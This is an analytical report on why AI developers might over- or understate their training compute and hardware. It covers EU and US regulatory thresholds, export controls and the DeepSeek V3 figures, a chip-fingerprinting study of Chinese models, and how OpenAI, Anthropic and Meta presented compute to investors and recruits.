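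Appearing to be below the threshold also doesn't help for long. If a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year, as the industry's has on average, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A company that understates the compute of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP will probably be far over the threshold with its next model. The false figure delays the company's obligations until then, but the company still has to explain the old documentation if the AI Office asks.

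The leading developers gain little by appearing to be below the EU's threshold, because everyone assumes they are above it. Companies slightly behind them have the most to gain. In California and New York, where the threshold is 10^26 operations, a low compute figure is most valuable to larger companies because of the revenue test.

### Legal ways to escape the duties

A developer whose model is over the EU's compute threshold can report its true compute and argue that the heavier duties shouldn't apply. Article 52 lets the developer argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. If the Commission finds them insufficient,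 the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

A company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

Being able to appeal to the Commission makes lying less attractive. Suppose an appeal costs €0.3 million and succeeds one time in five. It is then worth €0.7 million on average, which is a fifth of €5 million minus the cost of the appeal. Lying is now the better option only if its expected gain exceeds €0.7 million, rather than zero. The break-even chance of being caught therefore falls from 8% to about 7% for the company with €2 billion in turnover, and from 33% to 29% for the one with €50 million. The effect is small because success is uncertain, but it would grow if the Commission granted exemptions more readily.

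A company can also try to get the threshold moved. The Commission has already raised its lower threshold once, from 10^22 FLOP in the consultation draft to 10^23 FLOP in the final text, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two. The Commission said the models below 10^23 FLOP in its original list of examples came from academics and non-profit groups doing research, and weren't typical of the models it wanted to regulate.

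The upper threshold has been slower to change. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Clark guessed in 2024 that Mistral, the French developer, had spent more than $10 million on its Mistral Large model, which would have put it around the 10^25 threshold. If so, that might help explain France's position.

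Support for changing the threshold doesn't always come from self-interest. Bertuzzi also names Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher known for warning about the technology's dangers, among the experts who favoured revising it. In April 2026 Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the official text from late July 2026, but the Commission's overview of the obligations describes it as "currently under review".

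Lobbying for a higher threshold has a big advantage over reporting a false figure, because nobody gets fined for it. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a company whose model used 2 × 10^25 FLOP would escape the presumption of systemic risk and could report its compute accurately. But the change would also benefit every competitor in the same range, including those that didn't pay for the lobbying, whereas a false figure benefits only the company that reports it. Each company therefore has some reason to leave the lobbying to trade associations and friendly governments.

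Companies can also seek looser rules for counting compute. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, urged the AI Office to recognise "the need for flexibility" while standards for measuring training compute develop. A company near the threshold could benefit from that flexibility as much as from a modestly higher one, but an honest company that fears a fine for an innocent error would also want it.

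### Gaming the threshold without lying

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the research arm of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, warns that companies will have an incentive to "game compute thresholds". Its examples are changes to the model or its training, and none involves a false report. A developer might limit its training compute and improve the model in other ways, such as by cleaning the data or training on a stronger model's outputs.

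Cohere's other example comes from Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. A developer could report its compute accurately and still avoid the order's requirements by keeping the biological share of its data low enough to qualify for the higher threshold.

Cohere builds models and has an interest in lighter rules, but any fixed threshold creates the incentive it describes. If a developer stays under the threshold by training a less capable model, the rule may have reduced the risk to the public. The incentive becomes a problem when the developer makes the model just as capable by other means and still avoids the duties.

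*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US regulator that would license advanced AI models, treats false reports as a smaller concern. It calls underreporting the planned compute and then training above the threshold "perhaps the least concerning" of the obvious ways to evade such a regulator. Only a few data centres have the enormous amount of hardware that large training runs need. Cloud companies could check who their customers are and what they are doing, which would make it harder to split one training run between several orders. Inspectors could also audit the largest sites.

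*Certified Safe* based part of that argument on a rule in Executive Order 14110 that required companies to report any computing cluster with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. The rule ended when President Trump revoked the order. The customer checks and audits were proposals.

The rule would also have missed hardware capable of large training runs. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation would take chips with a combined peak speed of about 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second, a third of the reporting threshold. That is roughly 32,500 H100s at 16-bit precision. Reaching 10^25 FLOP under the same conditions would take about 3,250.

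*Certified Safe* is probably right that a company would struggle to hide a huge training run altogether. Its argument is much weaker for a company that openly trains a model and reports 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^25. Inspectors could confirm that the chips exist and still disagree with the company about utilisation or which computation to count.

A developer that reports a false compute figure may have more to fear from its employees than from inspectors. *Certified Safe* recalls the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker installed software in 11 million vehicles to cheat on emissions tests. Volkswagen gave regulators technical-sounding excuses until an employee ignored his instructions in August 2015 and told them the truth. An AI developer's engineers know roughly how many chips a run used and for how long, so all of them would have to keep quiet about a false figure. Volkswagen's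 managers took a similar risk, so the danger of exposure evidently doesn't deter everyone.

Developers seem more likely to avoid a threshold lawfully than to report false figures, since lawful avoidance brings most of the same savings without a fine. Either could produce a cluster of reported figures just below the threshold, so a cluster wouldn't by itself show that anyone had lied.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the 10^26 line

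On the day Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Mollick published an article in One Useful Thing about a new generation of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a well-known threshold and over ten times the compute used for GPT-4. He included Claude 3.7 and Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Anthropic then contacted him to correct this. According to a note Mollick added, the company told him that Claude 3.7 "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger.

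The two parts of the statement are consistent. At Clark's prices, $30 million buys about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP and $50 million buys 4.8 × 10^25. If Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at half the speed, the amounts would be about 1.4 and 2.4 × 10^25. All four amounts are well below 10^26 FLOP. Clark made his estimates a year earlier and Anthropic may have paid different prices, but the cost gives no reason to doubt the claim.

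Regulation seems a weak motive. President Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110 five weeks earlier, California hadn't yet passed SB 53, and a new export rule with a 10^26 FLOP threshold hadn't taken effect. The EU's threshold did matter for the future, but Anthropic volunteered a cost that suggests the model was above it. A company trying to look small to European regulators would have done better to leave the cost out.

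Anthropic might still have been somewhat concerned about regulation. It probably did much of Claude 3.7's training while the order was in force, and the order would have required it to report a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. If a widely read author had said that Claude 3.7 exceeded that threshold, people could have asked whether Anthropic had told the government.

Reputation is a more plausible motive. Mollick found Claude 3.7 similar to Grok 3 on standard tests and cleverer for his own uses. If Claude 3.7 had also taken far less compute, Anthropic looked efficient, which was especially welcome a few weeks after DeepSeek had drawn attention with its low reported costs. By promising much bigger models, Anthropic told readers that it could still compete on scale and discouraged them from concluding that a tenfold increase in compute had brought only a modest improvement.

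Or Anthropic may simply have wanted to correct a mistake, which a company would have reason to do whether or not it cared about efficiency. Mollick's short paraphrase doesn't show which motive it had. The correction was also vague. Anthropic didn't give him a FLOP figure, at least not one he published, and "not 10^26" and "a few tens of millions of dollars" rule out the largest models but leave the true amount uncertain by a factor of several.

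## Do export controls lead developers to report less compute, or to hide which chips they used?

US export controls restrict chips, not training compute. A Chinese developer can train a very large model without breaking US rules, but revealing which chips it used can get it or its suppliers into trouble. So the controls give it more reason to be vague about its hardware than to report a low FLOP figure.

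Understating compute helps a developer hide its use of banned chips only if the true total is so high that nobody would believe it had enough lawful ones. For example, a developer that used 10^25 FLOP over 75 days at 35% utilisation could have done so with about 4,500 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023, or with about 2,000 of its B200s, which the US has never allowed it to sell there. Reporting half as much compute would imply fewer chips, but it wouldn't make them look any more lawful.

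### The rules in late 2026

The US first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 that calculates about as fast at the precisions used in AI training but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. A tighter rule ended H800 sales to China a year later. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 are all from Nvidia's Hopper generation, and the B200 is from the newer Blackwell generation.

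In January 2026 the US began reviewing applications to sell H200s to China case by case, as Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) explains. Sellers had to arrange independent testing, and shipments to China couldn't exceed half of what US customers received. US approval didn't guarantee delivery, because Beijing also restricts H200 imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026, when Nvidia announced it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

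Chinese developers could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that runs US export controls, had advised that its rules didn't cover the service of providing computing capacity, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, thought such remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

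On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for anyone who knowingly supplies such chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. Data centres that were already providing it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

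The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits it works with. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units and a B200 for about 36,000, so a Chinese company reaches the threshold by renting about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. That is enough for a good-sized training run, but the threshold applies to the chips regardless of how the customer uses them.

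BIS now also maintains that renting this capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past arrangements "contestable". Either way, a developer that openly described renting Blackwell chips in 2025, when this appeared lawful, would have given BIS evidence against its cloud provider. Other developers might well decide not to disclose even arrangements that look legal today.

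The penalties for a developer are mostly indirect. BIS says it may put foreign companies involved in evading the rule on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, or temporarily prohibit exports to them. A cloud provider that serves Chinese customers without a licence faces "future export restrictions", which could cut off its supply of new chips. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese, and an unsatisfactory answer counts as a warning sign. A developer that names its chips therefore puts at risk both itself and the suppliers it needs for its next model.

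Congress may soon make it less useful for developers to stay silent about which chips they used. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are and report suspected diversion, as The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes. But a chip's location doesn't reveal who is renting it or which model it is training.

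### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute about a Chinese developer's compute concerns DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives unusually full figures. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 to teach the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. DeepSeek calculated a cost of $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

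That total isn't what DeepSeek paid. If an H800 cost $30,000, a round number chosen for illustration, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million. The total also depends heavily on the assumed rent. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) assumed a lower rent and estimated that a run like V3's would cost $2.9 million, even though its estimate of the chip-hours was close to DeepSeek's.

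DeepSeek states that the figure covers only the "official training" of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. This main exclusion is disclosed in the introduction, but the abstract gives the chip-hours for V3's "full training", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean all the compute DeepSeek used on the model. The figure also leaves out the training of V3's teacher, R1, the omission that Casper and colleagues criticised.

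On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that AI developers would need far fewer chips than expected. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure had already been public for a month. Commentators often compared it with the billions that American companies were spending, but those billions paid for data centres and chips that would serve many models and customers.

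### Is the figure for the run believable?

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so its pre-training compute is:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This comes to about 343 trillion FLOP per second per chip over 2.664 million chip-hours. The H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion, so utilisation was about 35%, well within the typical range. But DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, and utilisation was only 17% when measured against the chip's 8-bit peak. That is slightly low, but DeepSeek kept some operations at higher precision, and the H800's slow connections make high utilisation harder.

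*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* used its own formulas and got 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B is also less surprising than it first appears, because a difference in design accounts for nearly all of the gap in chip-hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta used 30.84 million H100 hours to train this model, which performed about as well as V3 or worse. That is 11 times as many hours as V3 took. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text.

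These checks can't rule out every false figure. Anyone can download V3 and confirm its size, but only DeepSeek knows how much text it used to train the model. If DeepSeek had used 29.6 trillion tokens and 5.3 million chip-hours but reported half of each, the calculated utilisation would still be 35%. This possibility isn't evidence that DeepSeek did so.

The checks also can't show which chips DeepSeek used. An H100 has about the same peak speed as an H800, so the calculation would give much the same result if DeepSeek had used H100s, which the US had banned from sale to China. Nor can the checks show how many chips DeepSeek owned, since it could have trained V3 on 2,048 chips and had tens of thousands more.

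### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told CNBC in January 2025 that, as he understood it, DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s but couldn't talk about them because of the export controls. He gave no evidence. His company sold training data to DeepSeek's American competitors, and he was publicly urging the US government to do more to beat China in AI.

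SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry, published a more careful estimate that month. It also put DeepSeek's fleet at around 50,000 Hopper chips but thought only about 10,000 were H100s. Most of the rest were H800s and H20s, which Nvidia made to comply with the export rules for China. A fleet that size would be 24 times as large as the cluster that trained V3, but DeepSeek's account of the run could still be accurate.

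In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the controls and had tried to get around them through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The official didn't publish evidence. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both Nvidia and the US government had an interest in their own account. Nvidia wanted to keep selling to China and avoid a reputation for losing track of its chips. The government had to defend its controls, which would look pointless if DeepSeek had reached the frontier with a few lawful chips, whereas smuggling would be a reason to enforce them better.

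According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, DeepSeek's chief executive said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A company pretending it hardly needed chips would be unlikely to say this. The remark fits a developer that had too few chips and worked hard to use them well, but a company with some smuggled H100s might also have wanted more.

Export controls don't explain the V3 figures very well. DeepSeek named the chip and gave the exact number, though it could have avoided questions about its hardware by publishing only the model's size and training data. It also repeatedly called its training "economical", which suggests it wanted a reputation for efficiency. The controls may still have influenced which chips it was willing to name, since the H800 was the safest choice.

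### What the models give away

Other Chinese developers named the H800. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, collected the hardware details that developers had published. Baidu reported using 2,016 H800s for ERNIE 4.5, and MiniMax reported 512 for MiniMax-M1. But these disclosures can't show whether a developer would be as open about a chip it wasn't supposed to have.

In November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* presented a way to identify hardware from a model's published parameters, which can partly answer this question. Before training starts, software fills the model with random numbers, dividing the job among the chip's processor cores. The pattern therefore depends on how many cores the chip has. Hopper chips have 132, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version.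 Training changes the numbers but leaves traces of the original pattern. The researchers generated the patterns that different chips would produce and looked for a match in the published parameters.

Researchers found Blackwell patterns in six models released since April 2026: two from DeepSeek, two from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper. The matches were far too strong to be coincidence. With about 6 trillion combinations, the researchers expected the best chance match to reach about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest evidence for each of the six models reached at least 49.

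Unemployment Labs cautions that the pattern shows only which kind of chip created the starting values, and that a developer could in principle have trained the model on another kind. The pattern also doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* noted at the time that renting Blackwell chips abroad appeared to be legal. Mahadik (2026), in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models*, reports that Will DePue, who leads the group, used to work for OpenAI, a competitor of all four companies. His background matters less than it would if the claim couldn't be checked, because other researchers can download the models and repeat the test. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) found no comment from the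 companies in the sources it reviewed.

Unemployment Labs' table of models records that DeepSeek disclosed using H800s for V3 and that Moonshot did the same for Kimi K2 and K2.5, but it records no hardware disclosure for any of the six Blackwell models. One would expect this pattern if developers named only lawful chips.

The timing doesn't fit perfectly, though. MiniMax named H800s for M1, but the table also lists no disclosure for its April 2026 model, MiniMax-M2.7, which matches Hopper. MiniMax may have stopped naming its chips before it switched to Blackwell. It could have had commercial reasons, or it could have used H100s or H200s, which leave the same pattern as H800s. Because these chips leave the same pattern, the Hopper match for V3 doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used the H800s it named.

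The technique can also roughly test whether developers are honest about their hardware. Unemployment Labs found 24 models whose developers had publicly named their chips, and its results matched the developer's claim for all of them. The test would miss the lie developers are most tempted to tell, which is naming an H800 after using an H100. Still, the results suggest that developers who don't want to reveal a Blackwell chip leave it out rather than claim they used an older one.

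There's less sign that these developers are hiding how much compute they used. Unemployment Labs could still estimate the scale of each run from the model's size and the amount of training data. Its best estimates range from 500–600 Blackwell chips for MiniMax-M3 to 2,000–3,000 for Kimi K3, running for two to three months in most cases. These estimates are very uncertain, and the full range for Kimi K3 is 1,000 to 8,000 chips. The same method gives 2,000–2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, compared with the 2,048 that DeepSeek reported.

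All the best estimates are above the new rule's threshold of about 330 B200s, which would apply if the developers rented these chips abroad. Reporting 20% or even 50% less compute wouldn't bring most of them below it. Hiding the customer's identity would work better, and Chinese companies are already exploring ways to rent capacity in the US and Europe through local firms with no obvious connection to China, industry insiders said in the Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*.

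The four companies revealed information they hadn't put in writing when they published their models' parameters. Now that they know this, they may be able to prevent it by creating a model's starting values on a different chip. They could also stop releasing the parameters, but they would lose the users and goodwill that open models bring.

### Do developers exaggerate their use of Chinese chips?

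A Chinese developer has two reasons to give domestic chips more credit than they deserve. Beijing wants its technology companies to stop depending on Nvidia, and a model trained on Huawei chips raises no questions about smuggling. Without lying, the developer could announce that it had used domestic chips for a model and leave out that it had used them only for the last stage of training, or only for serving users.

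A model can be trained on more than one kind of chip. Unemployment Labs found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code was built mostly on parameters from its Hopper period but had a small part that matched Blackwell. Moonshot could truthfully have named either chip. A developer that used both Huawei and Nvidia chips would have a similar choice, and would presumably name Huawei.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that also develops AI, said it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large systems of specialised chips. Unemployment Labs found no Nvidia pattern in the released parameters, which is consistent with the claim but only weakly confirms it. The technique depends on the software as well as the chip, so a developer that set up its model in an unusual way might leave no recognisable pattern even on Nvidia hardware. Still, saying "entirely" would be risky if it were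 false, because a single Nvidia match would disprove it.

The claims about DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, are harder to assess. People familiar with the matter told the Hindustan Times that DeepSeek had been training it on Huawei's Ascend chips. They added that if DeepSeek trained the model "mainly" on those chips, success would show that China's chips could handle the largest training runs. "Mainly" could mean 51% of the compute or 99%. If DeepSeek releases V5's parameters, outsiders can look for a pattern associated with Nvidia chips, but they won't be able to tell how much of the compute came from each type of chip.

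The wider evidence suggests that Nvidia remained dominant. The newest models that Unemployment Labs could test from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Nvidia's Hopper chips, and the Hindustan Times reported that China's top developers still relied on Nvidia for their flagship models, especially in the early stages of training. Training a leading model without Nvidia is therefore a rare claim, which gives developers more to gain from exaggerating, though this evidence doesn't show that any particular company did. Chinese listing prospectuses deserve more trust than press releases on this point, because companies can be liable for what they say in them.

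### The American rule that counted FLOP

For a few months, US export policy also gave American developers a reason to report less compute. The AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have controlled exports of some models' parameters if training had taken more than 10^26 FLOP. To run a model in a foreign data centre, an American company might have needed a licence if it had trained the model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, while a company reporting 0.9 × 10^26 would not have.

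Very few companies were in that position. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that only about two publicly available models had used more than 10^26 FLOP as of April 2025. Kumar and Manning expected between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028, so the incentive would have spread quickly if the rule had survived.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. BIS withdrew it in November 2026 and, as Morrison Foerster notes, also removed the export category for model parameters. American developers might therefore have spent about four months preparing for the threshold, but it never bound them. If reported figures start to cluster just below 10^26 FLOP, the state laws in California and New York are a much more likely cause than export controls.

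## When does a high figure impress investors and recruits, and when does a low one?

Regulators and export controls give a developer reasons to make its compute use look low. Investors and recruits mostly give it reasons to make that use look high, though they care more about compute capacity than about the FLOP used to train any one model. A low figure can also appeal to investors, especially once they start worrying about costs.

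### Why chips convince people more than plans do

Compute is expensive and scarce. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and Epoch AI put the rise in chip rental prices at about 30% in the first months of 2026. A company with a lot of chips has found financial backing, and it can serve customers a rival might have to turn away.

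Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A researcher choosing between two employers will therefore care much more about the chips available for experiments than about the size of the last big training run.

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an expensive action can be credible evidence of a quality when words aren't, provided the action costs more for people who lack that quality. Suppose a cluster of chips costs $10 billion, and investors value any developer that has one at $5 billion more. A strong developer earns $9 billion by using the chips, for a net gain of $4 billion. A weak one earns $3 billion, for a net loss of $2 billion. Only the strong developer buys the cluster, so investors can infer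 from the purchase that the developer is strong. They can't infer this from a press release about a future cluster, because both developers would issue one.

Chips become a weaker signal when their owner can easily rent them out. If the weak developer could earn back $8 billion from tenants, it would gain $3 billion overall, so it would buy the cluster too. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceX's data centres show that it can finance and build them quickly, but they are weaker evidence of how well its own AI lab uses chips.

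Many announcements describe something between a plan and a working cluster. Meta signed a $14.2 billion contract with the cloud company CoreWeave that runs to the end of 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. Epoch AI worked out from CoreWeave's accounts that Meta was spending at most $800 million a year under the contract in early 2026. A signed contract is better evidence than a plan because the company owes the money, but most of the computing power covered by this one wasn't yet available.

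Plans can also stall. The Information reported that Stargate, the data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, later floundered, although a Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, did open. Even after chips are installed, their owner may not use them as planned. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which it said it would use to train frontier models. The largest training run it disclosed the following year, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000.

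### What OpenAI showed investors

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published power capacity figures covering several years. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster if only it had more compute* reports that OpenAI set these figures beside its revenue while it was raising money.

| Year | Capacity at year end | Revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
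| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | Over $20 billion | Over $10.5 billion |

The ratio is almost constant, which makes the chart persuasive. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said more compute would have brought in customers and revenue faster. An investor who believes her should want to pay for more chips.

But the chart would look the same if revenue were driving compute, because a company that sells more can afford to rent more. Also, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, which don't earn anything until later. Her claim is most believable for periods when OpenAI had to limit customers' use because it had run out of chips.

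The capacity figures seem sound. Epoch AI converted the 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and separately estimated 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud spending. For 2024, the estimate from spending was higher than the one from power, the opposite of what one would expect if OpenAI had exaggerated its capacity. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that OpenAI meant the power of whole buildings, including cooling, in which case less of the 1.9 gigawatts would go to the chips.

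Rounding affects the growth rate more than the latest total. A published figure of 0.2 gigawatts could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so OpenAI's capacity may have grown by a factor of about 7 to 13 in two years. "Roughly tripling each year" is a fair but imprecise summary.

### The April 2026 memo

In April 2026 OpenAI sent some of its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI said it had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 and estimated that Anthropic had 1.4. It expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 a year later, and planned to reach 30 itself by 2030, according to Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI described its position as "materially ahead and widening".

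OpenAI had good reasons to send the memo when it did. Anthropic had just announced a powerful new model, Mythos, and both companies were moving towards selling shares to the public. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) notes that critics had also called OpenAI's building programme too costly. OpenAI was therefore partly using the memo to defend money it had already committed.

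Only the 1.9 gigawatts already existed. OpenAI had identified more than 8 of the 30 gigawatts, and a source told Kim that the company could see where another 14 would come from, which leaves about 8 unaccounted for. To reach 30 gigawatts, OpenAI would have to grow its capacity by about 74% a year for five years. That is slower than its recent pace, but at that scale shortages of chips, power and money could easily slow it down.

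A company that gives a figure for a rival has the opposite incentive from the one it has for itself, so one might expect OpenAI to have put Anthropic's capacity too low. The evidence for 2025 doesn't support that. Anthropic's reported cloud spending that year was $6.8 billion, about 42% of OpenAI's. If capacity had followed spending, Anthropic would have had around 0.8 gigawatts, well under the 1.4 that OpenAI gave it. Epoch AI suggests several explanations for the gap, among them cheaper chips and growth that came late in the year. It also counts 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents at two Amazon sites that mostly or entirely serve Anthropic, before adding the chips Anthropic rents elsewhere. Its own estimate for the company is 1.19 million, with a wide range, and that fits the memo reasonably well. (The fit is partly built in, since Epoch AI used the memo as its main input.)

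OpenAI's forecast for Anthropic looks less reliable. By May, outside forecasters expected both companies to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. In the third quarter Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, and its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year against OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI had planned to spend about $50 billion for the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. So Anthropic's spending had risen from about two-fifths of OpenAI's to perhaps four-fifths. This is hard to reconcile with a widening lead, though OpenAI couldn't have known about some of Anthropic's biggest deals, which came after the memo.

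### When investors prefer a smaller number

A few months before the memo, Anthropic was making the opposite pitch, presenting lower spending as prudence. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference in December 2025 that some players were "YOLO-ing" (taking reckless bets), and said on a podcast in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than others. This pitch appeals to investors who fear that a company has promised to pay for more chips than demand will require.

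Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose with demand, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in early April, and its users ran into outages. OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic's caution now looked "less like discipline". When reporters asked Anthropic for a response, it pointed them to a statement by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, rather than defending its thrift, according to Quartz (2026). Rao called a new deal with Google and Broadcom "our most significant compute commitment to date". The deal was for about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027.

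Anthropic moved from advertising restraint to advertising scale within about two months. The electric utilities that Kim and Lyon studied similarly changed their tone as their circumstances changed. Anthropic had spent less and was now committing to spend much more, and nothing suggests that either of its statements was false.

Some investors look at revenue per megawatt, and on that measure a lower compute figure helps. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about technology companies, put Anthropic's 2026 revenue at $50 million per megawatt, against a computing cost of $10 million to $15 million. The result depends on which megawatts are counted. Anthropic's revenue in its first profitable quarter was $10.9 billion, or $43.6 billion annualized. At $50 million per megawatt, that implies about 870 megawatts, far less than the 1.4 gigawatts OpenAI thought Anthropic already had at the end of 2025. Tunguz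 presumably counted only the power used to serve customers and left out research and training.

A rival's estimate of a company's capacity also affects how much revenue the company appears to earn per megawatt. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was $4.5 billion. At 1.4 gigawatts it earned about $3.2 million per megawatt, but at 0.8 gigawatts it would have earned $5.6 million. A rival would choose the higher capacity to make Anthropic look wasteful or the lower one to make it look small.

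By August 2026 OpenAI was emphasising efficiency too. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that the value of OpenAI's computing lay in "more useful intelligence from every unit of compute". She said that a new model used 54% fewer output tokens than a competitor's on a coding test, and that OpenAI's first custom chip delivered more work per kilowatt than the alternatives. She also listed ten chip, cloud and energy partners. She justified pursuing both efficiency and more computing by arguing that cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile, so an efficient company ends up needing more chips. That may be right, but the argument also suits a company that has already committed to buying them.

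### What Meta promised researchers

Mark Zuckerberg made compute part of his recruiting pitch when he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In July he promised the lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher" in the industry. According to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg details Meta's superintelligence plans* (2025), he also wrote that Meta would put "hundreds of billions of dollars into compute" and could fund this from its own business. Candidates could take the point about funding as a dig at OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on outside money.

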